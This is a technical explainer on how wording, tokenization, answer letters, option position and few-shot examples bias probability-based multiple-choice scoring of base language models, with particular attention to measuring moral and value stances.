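# Wording, letter, position and few-shot label biases in multiple-choice scoring of base language models

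## How a base model's answer is read from its probabilities

A base language model is a neural network that has been trained only to predict text and has not yet had the further training that would make it an assistant. To put a multiple-choice question to it, researchers write the question as text, compute the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as the continuation, and take the most probable answer as the model's choice. Developers test a model's knowledge this way throughout training. Other researchers have used the method on questions with no agreed answer, about morals, politics and the conduct of AI systems, and interpret the probabilities as a sign of what the model favours.

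The probabilities depend not only on what the answers mean but also on how many other ways each answer could be worded, how the tokenizer splits it, its letter, its place in the list and the examples before the question. A model has a stance only if its preference for an answer's content stays the same when wording, letter, position and examples change.

### Tokens, probabilities and base models

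Language models process text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these next-token probabilities add up to 1. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and repeats the computation.

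A base model treats an instruction as more text to complete. If the prompt asks for an opinion on assisted suicide and the reasons for it, a likely continuation is another exam question or a forum-style reply. Even a fluent explanation would be what some author might write next, and a different opening line would lead the model to imitate a different author. When a base model misses the task, the usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which places several solved examples before the question to make the task clear from the pattern.

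Written answers also need a grader that can recognise the same idea in different words, and the best automatic tools for this are themselves language models. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this difficulty of matching meanings the "Key Problem" of evaluation. A multiple-choice question avoids it by fixing the possible answers in advance. The field therefore uses both methods. For example, *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, computes the log-probability of each candidate answer for base models and asks instruction-tuned models to write an answer.

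When a question is about a stance, there is another reason to read the probabilities instead of a written answer. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws from when the prompt casts it as a particular persona. A written answer is a single draw from that distribution, while the probabilities give the distribution itself, or at least the part that the question covers.

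### One moral question, scored three ways

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a survey of moral scenarios, each with two possible actions and presented in several question forms. They sampled written answers from 28 models, all of them fine-tuned. The same question forms can be used with base models once the instructions ("Respond solely with yes or no") are removed. One of the dilemmas, slightly reworded here, concerns a friend who gambles, and the two actions are "I let my friend gamble" and "I freeze my friend's account".

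Answer-text scoring leaves the options out of the prompt:

```
Question: Your friend is addicted to gambling and about to lose
everything. You can freeze their account. What do you do?
Answer:
```

The researcher appends each action in turn and computes its probability. An answer *a* usually spans several tokens *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, and its probability after the prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products get very small, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

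$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its probability is the product of the token probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the six tokens of "I freeze my friend's account" have probabilities 0.2, 0.01, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The answer's probability is then 0.00012. If the five tokens of "I let my friend gamble" have probabilities 0.2, 0.01, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, that answer's probability is 0.00006.

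Letter scoring lists the options and compares only the tokens for the letters:

```
Question: [the same scenario] Which of the following would you do?
 A. I let my friend gamble
 B. I freeze my friend's account
Answer:
```

When options are scored by letter, a single pass through the model is enough, because each option's score is the probability of one token, " A" or " B", right after "Answer:". In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) used a prompt of this kind to ask 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Tice and colleagues ended their personality-test prompts with "Choice: (" and took the letter with the highest log-probability as the answer.

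Yes-or-no scoring turns the choice into a statement to accept or reject:

```
Question: [the same scenario] Do you prefer freezing the account
over letting your friend gamble?
Answer:
```

The researcher compares the probabilities of " yes" and " no". A similar method has the model complete a sentence with a verdict. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, ended their prompts with phrases such as "is morally" and compared 14 approving words ("acceptable", "justified") with 14 disapproving ones.

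Whatever the method, the options rarely take up all the probability. The rest goes to other continuations, and the total that falls on the strings under comparison is the mass on the listed answers. Researchers usually renormalize, which means that they divide each option's probability by that total so that the shares add up to 1:

$$\text{share of } a = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid x) + P(b \mid x)}$$

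The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, log *P*(*a*|*x*) − log *P*(*b*|*x*). They are zero when the options are level, positive when *a* leads, and about 0.69 when *a* is twice as probable as *b* (with natural logarithms, as throughout). Renormalizing does not change them, since the total cancels in the ratio. With invented figures again, the three methods might give this for the gambling dilemma:

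| Method | Freeze | Let gamble | Share for freezing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text | 0.00012 | 0.00006 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Letter | 0.20 (" B") | 0.30 (" A") | 40% | −0.41 |
| Yes or no | 0.09 (" yes") | 0.03 (" no") | 75% | 1.10 |

The shares in the two rows look similar, but the first row's are computed from less than 0.02% of the probability and the second row's from half of it. Mass can also be low in practice. On an earlier set of prompts, with Meta's small open model Llama-3.2-1B, Liga and colleagues found that a frame without the word "morally" put only 2 to 16% of the probability on evaluative words. Adding two short priming sentences, one ending in "good" and the other in "bad", raised this to between 31 and 63%. Their main score subtracts the probability of the disapproving words from that of the approving words, so when all these words together hold 2%, the score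 cannot exceed 0.02. For prompts with little mass, they therefore used a difference of logarithms, which is a log-odds between the two groups of words.

### What else enters the score

Nothing guarantees that the three rows of such a table agree, because each method lets in different influences besides content.

Answer-text scoring is the method most sensitive to wording. A model that leans towards freezing the account can also express this as "I call the bank" or "I block the card", but the score leaves out the probability of those strings. This division of probability among different strings for the same answer is called surface form competition. Scherrer and colleagues define an action's probability as the sum over every token sequence that expresses it. Nobody can list all of those sequences, so they estimated the sum by sampling answers and sorting them. A single string captures only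 a share of that sum, and the share may be larger for one action than for the other. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) also warns that the method can mix up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as natural language. Longer answers tend to score lower because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below 1.

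Letter scoring removes most of the effect of an option's length and phrasing, because it compares only single letters. But it can be affected by a model's preference for a particular letter or place in the list. Neither preference can affect answer-text scoring as long as the prompt leaves out the other options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) makes this contrast explicit and runs its letter prompts in both the original and the reversed order. Some researchers use a hybrid form that lists the options without letters and scores their full text, so the order can matter again.

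Yes-or-no scoring depends on how likely the model is to produce "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. The order of the two actions in the question can also affect the score.

How the tokenizer cuts the answer into tokens and which solved examples are used affect all three methods. In *OLMES*, a standard for evaluating base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out that most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. They put a space before each option's letter so that its token matches the one the model has to produce after "Answer:". OLMES uses five solved examples per task and balances their labels to avoid, say, four As and one B.

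Few-shot examples are a particular problem for stance questions. A solved example from a science test shows the correct answer, but a solved moral dilemma has to favour some action. A researcher who adds examples to make the format clear therefore also shows the model a series of moral choices.

### Why stance questions are more exposed

The same influences affect knowledge tests, but an answer key makes at least the gross failures visible. Biderman and colleagues ran several pretrained models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, using no examples. Falcon-7B got 40.2% right with answer-text scoring but only 25.9% with letters, which is about what guessing would give. Mistral-7B did better with letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% for answer text. Falcon's result shows that its letter probabilities carry almost no information about science. If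 the same model is given a moral dilemma in the same format, its letter probabilities will still yield two shares that add up to 100%, and nothing in the output will show that they are uninformative.

The answer key also lets researchers choose between corrections by counting correct answers. To offset the penalty on long answers, they can divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters. They can also subtract the log-probability that the answer has without the question. Gu and colleagues compared such corrections on 15 base models and found that the best one depends on the test. Dividing by characters gave the highest accuracy for every model on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, and subtracting gave it for every model on the science test OpenBookQA. The gambling dilemma has no correct answer, so researchers can't use accuracy to choose a correction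 for it.

Then there is the size of the number. A knowledge test usually needs only the winner, so a disturbance that leaves the order of the options intact does no harm to accuracy. In a survey, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stress, the distribution over the answers is itself the result. Take the answer-text figures from the table. Without correction, the share for freezing is 67%. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens before renormalizing makes it 61%, and dividing by the number of characters makes it 53%. The winner is the same each time, and a knowledge test would record no difference. A report on the model's values could describe the same model as leaning clearly one way or as nearly undecided. (After such a division the shares are no longer true probabilities of the model, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*,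 note about their own length-corrected scores.)

An answer key only partly protects a model ranking from the effects of the evaluation setup. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models with two reasonable setups, which differed in the prompt format, the length correction, the metric and the way of combining tests. The two setups ranked the models in largely reverse order. A ranking of models by their values, which has no answer key, deserves at least as much suspicion.

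### Mimicking and masking a stance

An influence of this kind can *mimic* a stance, by producing an apparent preference for some content where the model has none, or *mask* a stance, by hiding a preference the model has.

In the letter row of the table, a bias toward " A" could mimic a moral leaning. " A" marks letting the friend gamble and gets 0.30, against 0.20 for " B". If the researcher swaps the options and the letters keep the same probabilities, the share for freezing rises from 40% to 60%. Either order alone would suggest a moral leaning. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, shows this effect on a survey question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked for the respondent's sex, the order of the two answers determined whether GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

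A model that answers at random can appear to have a personality trait. In Tice and colleagues' personality test, two of the four options in each question express a high degree of the trait, so picking letters at random gives a score of 50%. A model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed scored higher on the "dark" traits, such as psychopathy, than a model trained on the full text. Tice and colleagues suspect that the first model had a poor idea of how an "AI system" should behave, so its answers drifted towards chance. That would raise its score on any trait where other models score well below 50%.

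Letter bias can mask a preference between the answers. A model might give both letters 0.25 in the original order and so appear neutral. After the swap, " A" marks freezing and gets 0.40, while " B" gets 0.10. The model favours freezing, but in the original order its bias towards the letter A exactly cancelled this preference.

Real cases are harder to recognise because a masked stance and a missing one can produce the same scores. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers added material meant to instil certain values from the first token of training. They tested the resulting base models with plain-text questions and counterbalanced answer choices. The treated model scored 52.1% and the ordinary one 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). After both models received the same further training as assistants, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. The researchers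 conclude that pretraining can instil the values but that later training is still necessary to turn them into behaviour. Alternatively, the base models' preferences may already have differed, and the plain-text format may have obscured the difference. Counterbalancing makes a simple preference for one position an unlikely explanation, but it does not correct for a model that handles the format badly.

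## Competition between different wordings of one answer

In answer-text scoring, surface form competition occurs when different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. The probabilities of all possible continuations sum to 1, so any probability the model gives to other wordings is unavailable to the listed one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition* and argued that it makes models look worse at multiple-choice questions than they are.

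Their main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A person reading the list easily picks "Whirlpool bath", but a model that isn't given the list assigns much more probability to "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". "Puddle" may then win even though most of the model's probability goes to sensible answers.

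In a second example, the question is which North American nation has the most people. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the researcher replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability, although the model's factual knowledge is the same. Even strings that differ only in capitalization compete for probability in this way.

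### Dividing by a neutral prompt

"Whirlpool bath" is an improbable phrase almost anywhere, so Holtzman and colleagues measure how much more probable the question makes it. They divide the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, which for CommonsenseQA is "? the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that "Puddle" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00005 after the neutral prompt, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.0004 and 0.000001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "Whirlpool bath" gets the higher score because its probability is 400 times what it was after the neutral prompt, compared with 20 times for "Puddle". The logarithm of this score is the answer's log-probability after the question minus its log-probability after the neutral prompt,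 which is the subtraction that worked best on OpenBookQA in the OLMES comparison.

For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters and no solved examples in the prompt, the accuracies in percent were:

| Test | Raw probability | Log-probability per token | Divided by neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
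| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The division gave the best or joint best result on 10 of the 16 test sets for this model. HellaSwag and ARC Easy were among the exceptions. A program wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many of them are on topic but strange in themselves. A reader can often spot the right ending by its coherence alone, and the division removes this information. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, such as the one about ocean water evaporating and condensing, so a model's tendency to assign higher probability to familiar phrases helps it there.

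An answer's probability apart from the question can therefore be either a nuisance or evidence. On a science test, researchers can tell which by checking the answer key.

### Scoring the question instead of the answer

If the division improves results, that does not show that competition was the problem. "Whirlpool bath" has many synonyms, but it is also rare, so the division would help it even if it had no synonyms.

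Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, for a more direct test. An original item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the flipped version, each option comes first ("It was crowded so", "It was 3 AM so") and the model predicts "the bar closed". The model scores the same string each time, so the competing wordings are the same for every option. In the original version, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the second was about 55 times less probable despite giving practically the same reason. In the flipped version, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either one.

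Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main cause of raw scoring's poor results, but their accuracy figures support this less clearly than the example does. The flipped test removes competition, so it should raise accuracy. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, accuracy rose for four, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. Dividing by the neutral prompt on the original items gave that model 89.2%, although in theory the two methods should select the same answers. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the difference to the less natural phrasing of the flipped items, since "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites. That may be right, but then the test cannot show how much competition lowers accuracy.

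Most questions cannot be reversed by hand, but a language model can be trained on reversed text, so that it predicts the previous token. Such a model can compute the probability of the question given each answer. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained reversed models and compared them with ordinary models trained on the same data. With 8 billion parameters, the reversed model scored 48.4% on OpenBookQA, against 45.0% for the ordinary model, and 45.0% on CommonsenseQA, against 39.2%. It also did better on a logic test and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. It did worse on the other seven tests, including HellaSwag, where it scored 49.2% against 71.6%.

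The results resemble those for the neutral prompt, with gains on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA and a large loss on HellaSwag. This fits the idea that competition matters more on some tests than on others. However, the measurement is confounded because reversed text is harder to learn (the training loss was 2 to 2.5% higher) and some questions are easier to predict from their answers than others.

### When competition cannot change the choice

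None of these experiments measures competition itself. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, gave it a definition. For each listed answer *a*, let 𝒢ₐ be the set of all strings that express the same answer, including *a* itself. This is the answer's equivalence class. For "whirlpool bath" it might contain "bath", "bathtub" and so on. The amount of competition is the probability that the classes hold beyond the listed strings:

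$$\text{competition} = \sum_{a} \big( P(\mathcal{G}_a \mid x) - P(a \mid x) \big)$$

A prediction free of competition would choose the class with the highest total probability across all its wordings. Nobody can compute this total exactly, but competition is at most 1 − *M*, where *M* is the total probability of the listed answers, because the competing strings can only hold the remaining probability.

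From this follows a condition under which competition cannot change the choice. Let *a* be the most probable listed answer and *b* the runner-up. The choice is safe if

$$1 - M < P(a \mid x) - P(b \mid x)$$

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The listed answers total 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" wins whatever the other strings are.

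The condition guarantees only which answer wins. Measuring a stance also requires the size of the preference, which the same worst-case reasoning can bound. The renormalized share for "whirlpool bath" is 0.55/0.90, or 61%. If the remaining 0.10 all belongs to "puddle", the share falls to 55%, and if it all belongs to "whirlpool bath", the share rises to 65%. With two answers, the width of this range always equals the missing mass, so it is 10 percentage points here and would be 98 if the listed answers held only 2% of the mass.

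### What happens when the prompt lists the options

An obvious way to raise the mass is to show the model which strings are available. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with several models, among them three base models: two sizes of GPT-3 and OPT 30B, an open model from Meta. One prompt contained only the question, another added the options as running text, and a third gave them letters and scored the letters. With one solved example in the prompt, OPT 30B produced these results on CommonsenseQA:

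| The prompt shows | Mass on the listed answers | Questions where the choice is safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.6% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Options as text | 75.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% |
| Options with letters | 97.3% | 54.6% | 18.4% |

The total probability of the listed strings rises from near zero to nearly one, while accuracy falls to slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. The model has learned from the prompt that a letter comes next, but its choice of letter is unrelated to the question. Competition between wordings is therefore not what limits this model's accuracy, which is highest when the listed strings hold less than 2% of the probability.

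Larger base models handle lettered options better. The largest GPT-3 base model also lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA when the options had letters (from 63.5% to 48.3%), but it gained accuracy on OpenBookQA (33.0% to 39.0%) and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (38.5% to 41.2%).

Wiegreffe and colleagues also separated the effect of the options from that of the question. On MMLU with no solved examples, their models put an average of 67% of the probability on the options when the prompt contained only those options, compared with 0% when the prompt was empty. Adding the question to a prompt raised this probability by only 3 points on average, but raised accuracy by 12. The model mostly gets the strings to use from the list of options and uses the question to choose among them.

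High mass is therefore not evidence that a base model has compared the contents of the options. On moral questions, a letter prompt with 97% mass could satisfy the condition above for most items without measuring the model's moral judgments.

For base models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend leaving the options out and dividing by the neutral prompt. In their experiments, the division nearly always raised accuracy when the prompt left the options out. OPT 30B went from 27.8% to 51.0% on OpenBookQA with one solved example. They nevertheless raise an objection to it, which starts from Bayes' rule:

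$$\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x)}$$

The probability of the question, *P*(*x*), is the same for every option, so ranking the answers by the left-hand side is the same as ranking them by *P*(*x*|*a*), the probability of the question given the answer. The division removes the competition between synonymous answers, but it introduces competition between questions and so penalizes an answer for being right for many of them. "Wrong" fits questions about theft, lying, cruelty and thousands of other things, so the probability given that answer is divided among all of them. A rarer verdict such as "a breach of etiquette" fits fewer questions, so each can receive a larger share.

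### A moral verdict split among synonyms

Suppose that a prompt ends with "Lying to protect a friend is" and that a base model gives the following probabilities to the next word (the figures are invented):

| Word | Probability |
|---|---|
| acceptable | 0.14 |
| wrong | 0.10 |
| immoral | 0.08 |
| unethical | 0.07 |

Comparing only "acceptable" and "wrong" reverses the model's apparent preference. In that comparison, "acceptable" has a share of 58% and log-odds of 0.34 in its favour, which suggests a lean towards approval. The three disapproving words have a combined probability of 0.25. Against that total, "acceptable" has a share of 36% and log-odds of −0.58, which clearly favours disapproval.

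The reason is that the two listed words represent their classes unequally. Let *c* be the fraction of a class's probability that the listed string holds. Then

$$\log\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\mathcal{G}_a \mid x)}{P(\mathcal{G}_b \mid x)} + \log\frac{c_a}{c_b}$$

"Acceptable" holds all of the approving probability in the table, and "wrong" holds 40% of the disapproving probability. The last term is therefore log(1/0.4), or 0.92, which is the full difference between −0.58 and 0.34. If both words held 40%, the term would be zero and the log-odds would be correct, even though other wordings held most of the probability. A stance score is correct only if the two fractions are equal, however small they are.

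The condition from Wiegreffe and colleagues would have shown the researcher only that competition *could* change the choice. The two words together have a probability of 0.24, so the missing 0.76 is far larger than the 0.04 gap between them, and the condition fails. It would fail in the same way if the missing 0.76 went to words like "a" and "something", which express no verdict. The limits on the share for "acceptable", 14% and 90%, are equally uninformative.

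Adding "immoral" and "unethical" to the list does not establish which side is more probable either. The four words have a total probability of 0.39, and disapproval now leads by 0.11, but the remaining 0.61 is unaccounted for. If "fine" has a probability of 0.07 and "okay" 0.06, approval leads again, 0.27 to 0.25. Longer word lists like those of Liga and colleagues make the comparison less dependent on any one word. But someone has to choose the words, and "wrong" can also mean "incorrect", while "acceptable" is weaker praise than "good". Two lists of equal length can also cover very different fractions of their classes.

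Dividing by a neutral prompt also requires choosing that prompt, and the choice can change which answer wins. After "Morally, this is", the model might give "wrong" a probability of 0.20 and "acceptable" 0.05. The division then yields 0.5 for "wrong" and 2.8 for "acceptable", so "acceptable" wins by a wide margin. After "The committee found this to be", the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.10, which yield 2.0 and 1.4, so "wrong" wins. Without an answer key, a researcher has no way to choose between the two prompts. The division can also remove part of the stance being measured. A model that rates nearly everything as wrong will favour "wrong" after the neutral prompt too, so the division cancels that general disapproval along with the effect of the word's frequency.

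### Frequent words

Apart from synonyms, a string's probability may be misleading because models give higher probability to answer words that are frequent in their training text, which is called common-token bias. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found this bias when GPT-3 sorted DBPedia texts into 14 topics. Every topic occurs equally often in the test, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Without solved examples in the prompt, the correlation between how often a topic's name occurs on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67. On factual questions, GPT-3 often gave a common entity such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one.

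The two effects often coincide, since a rare word usually has a more common synonym, but they can also oppose each other. "Wrong" is very common, which raises its probability, but it also has many synonyms, which lowers it. "Permissible" is rare and has more common synonyms, so both effects lower its probability. A researcher can test the same moral question by comparing "wrong" with "permissible" or "impermissible" with "fine", but the first comparison favours disapproval and the second favours approval, even before the model reads the case.

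### Long and short answers

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, the usual correction for the penalty on long answers, often helps. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a string roughly indicates how improbable it is in general. Dividing by length would then do approximately what the neutral prompt does.

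But the rough guide fails when some tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 8B on a topic classification task. With raw probabilities, the model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. With probabilities divided by length, it chose "Business & Finance" too often instead, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &" and raises the label's average.

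Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give an extreme example from a sentiment task, in which the correct label for an enthusiastic product review is "very positive". The raw scores were 0.86 for "positive" and 0.13 for "very positive". Length may not be the only reason "very positive" scored lower, since none of the three solved examples in the prompt had a label with "very". They also included the long opening sentence of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* as a possible label. Its raw probability was about 10⁻¹⁴, but after the correction for length it had the highest score, 0.41, because a model that has memorized the sentence gives nearly every word in it a probability close to 1.

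Dividing the raw probabilities by those after a neutral input also failed. The Dickens sentence is so improbable after a neutral input that the division raised it to 0.99. Correcting for length first and then dividing worked, and gave "very positive" 0.81. On OpenBookQA, without listing the options, this combination raised the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B (an average over the classes that is comparable to accuracy here) from 24.8 to 37.9, while the length correction alone reached 32.8. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 29.1 without correction, 37.4 with the length correction alone and 44.4 with the combination, so a larger model does not remove the problem.

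The combination is not always best. On SST-5, which has five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", it scored 38.2 with five solved examples, while raw probabilities scored 42.3. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that the examples had already shown the model all five labels, which made the correction unnecessary.

Scales of this kind are common in opinion surveys. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.20, "strongly" 0.08, and "agree" after "strongly" 0.9. The raw probability of "strongly agree" is 0.072, lower than that of "agree", so the model appears moderate. The correction for length raises "strongly agree" to the square root of 0.072, about 0.27, while "agree" stays at 0.20, so the model appears to hold a firm opinion. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observed this second distortion on SST-5, where the correction for length made the model choose the labels with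 "very" too often when the prompt had no examples.

### How much wording matters in newer models

Models better than the older GPT-3 and OPT might be less sensitive to wording. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* They trained a billion-parameter model on English web text and another on the same kind of text machine-translated into Spanish and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the content. With raw scoring, the first model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC Easy and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag.

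They then used another language model to generate up to five paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most probable wording. The gap on ARC Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the second model moved ahead by about one point. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences in which phrases were familiar to each model. The usual corrections did not remove the gap in a related comparison between English and Spanish models trained on the same content. On ARC Easy, it was 5.3 points with raw scores, 5.9 after dividing by the number of characters, 8.0 after dividing by the number of tokens, and 4.4 after subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question. The models performed equally well when they had to write their answers.

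Paraphrasing only the correct answer raised the accuracy of the paper's 8-billion-parameter English model on ARC Challenge from 54.4% to 68.2%. Similar tests on four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, three of them base models, gave gains of 5 to 9 points. These gains are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer had up to six wordings that could be chosen and each wrong answer had only one. With six correct wordings and three wrong ones, a random choice would be right two times out of three. On MMLU, the same test raised the smallest English model from 33.3% to 62.5%, which is close to that chance level. When every option had paraphrases, the model scored 34.0%.

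The fairer test shows that many individual answers can change while overall accuracy barely does. On ARC Easy, paraphrasing all the options changed the small English model's score by only 1.9 points, but 102 questions went from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In one question about identifying a mineral, the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a log-probability of −28.9. Rewording it as "Streak test" raised this to −10.6 and made it the highest-scoring option. The method chose the shortest option in 33.8% of the English questions, as often as the original scoring did, so the paraphrases did not win simply by being shorter.

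Another question has two opposite options, as stance questions often do. "They slow down" had a log-probability of −9.9 and "They speed up" −12.5, which gives slowing down log-odds of 2.6 and a share of 93%. With the most probable paraphrases, "Their speed decreases" (−8.2) and "Their speed increases" (−8.1), that share fell to just under half. If the question had been about values, a reader would have inferred a firm conviction from the first pair of wordings and none from the second.

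Paraphrases are promising for stance questions too, but the result can depend on how they are combined. Janeiro and colleagues take the most probable wording because they are testing for knowledge of a fact in any form. They also tried summing the probabilities of all the wordings, which is closer to the equivalence classes of Wiegreffe and colleagues, and got similar results on their knowledge tests. The two methods give different results for the verdict on lying to protect a friend. The most probable disapproving word, "wrong", has a probability of 0.10, below the 0.14 for "acceptable", so the disapproval shows up only in the sum of 0.25. But a sum grows with every paraphrase added, so the search for paraphrases needs to be equally thorough on both sides.

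Scale alone does not seem to make the probabilities of full sentences more decisive either. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned the options of almost 89,000 questions into complete statements, keeping the statements for each question as similar in form as they could. They had 95 base and instruction-tuned models rank the statements by perplexity, a measure based on the average log-probability per token, with no question in the prompt. The accuracy of this ranking rose only slowly with model size, while accuracy on ordinary prompts with listed options rose steeply. In nearly all the models, the average difference in perplexity between the first- and second-ranked statements was close to zero.

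With margins this small, a slightly more familiar phrase can determine which statement ranks first. Bondielli and colleagues caution that wording and competing paraphrases still affect their scores. The same effects can distort a whole-sentence comparison of "Lying to protect a friend is wrong" with "Lying to protect a friend is acceptable", and using a larger base model will not by itself make that comparison trustworthy.

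## "Yes" and " Yes": how tokenization splits an answer

Competing paraphrases are a problem even when a researcher compares only "yes" and "no", because "yes" can be written in several ways. "Yes", "yes", " Yes" and " yes" (the last two with a space in front) mean the same thing to a reader, but most language models have a separate token for each and give each its own probability. These versions compete just as "whirlpool bath" and "bathtub" do, although a researcher can list nearly all the versions of "yes".

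### Why one word has several tokens

A tokenizer treats two strings as different if they differ by a capital letter or a space. Developers build its vocabulary with a program that merges frequent strings in a large amount of text into tokens. The program normally starts by splitting the text just before each space. The resulting tokens can start with a space but cannot end with one, as *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. " Yes" is frequent in the middle of a line, "Yes" at the start of a line or after a quotation mark, and " yes" inside sentences, so each gets its own token.

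A letter with a leading space and the same letter without one start out as unrelated tokens. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. Training then brings the two versions closer together. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which examines this split in multiple-choice tests, compares the vectors for these tokens in Llama 3.1. "A" and " A" have a similarity of 0.60, where identical vectors score 1, while "A" and "B" have a similarity of 0.33. The model represents "A" and " A" as related, but their probabilities need not rise and fall together.

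### How the end of the prompt selects a version

Ordinary text has a space after the colon, as in "Answer: Yes", which the tokenizer splits into "Answer", ":" and " Yes". If the prompt ends at the colon, " Yes" is the natural next token, as in the training text. "Yes" without the space would produce "Answer:Yes", which looks like a typo.

If the prompt ends with a space after the colon, the tokenizer usually makes that space its own token, because no word follows it. The answer then has to be "Yes", since " Yes" would add a second space. But the model has rarely seen a lone space token before a word, because the tokenizer would have used " Yes" in its training text, so the lone space is a sign that something other than a word comes next. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) demonstrates this with the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". When a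 space is added to the end, the model's most likely continuation no longer matches the proverb.

Xu and colleagues call this the partial token problem, in which the prompt ends partway through a token that the finished text would contain. Their example is Llama-3.2-1B with the prompt "natural language processin". The letter "g" is the only sensible continuation, but the model gives it a probability of 0.002. The tokenizer always encodes " processing" as one token, so the sequence " process", "in", "g" never appeared in training. The whole phrase has a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ with its normal tokens and 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the forced cut, which is about 30 million times lower.

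Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, cut off in the middle of a token. On Chinese sentences, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 15% of the time, compared with 94% when the cut fell between tokens. Within a model family, the larger models lost at least as much accuracy as the smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer usually splits text.

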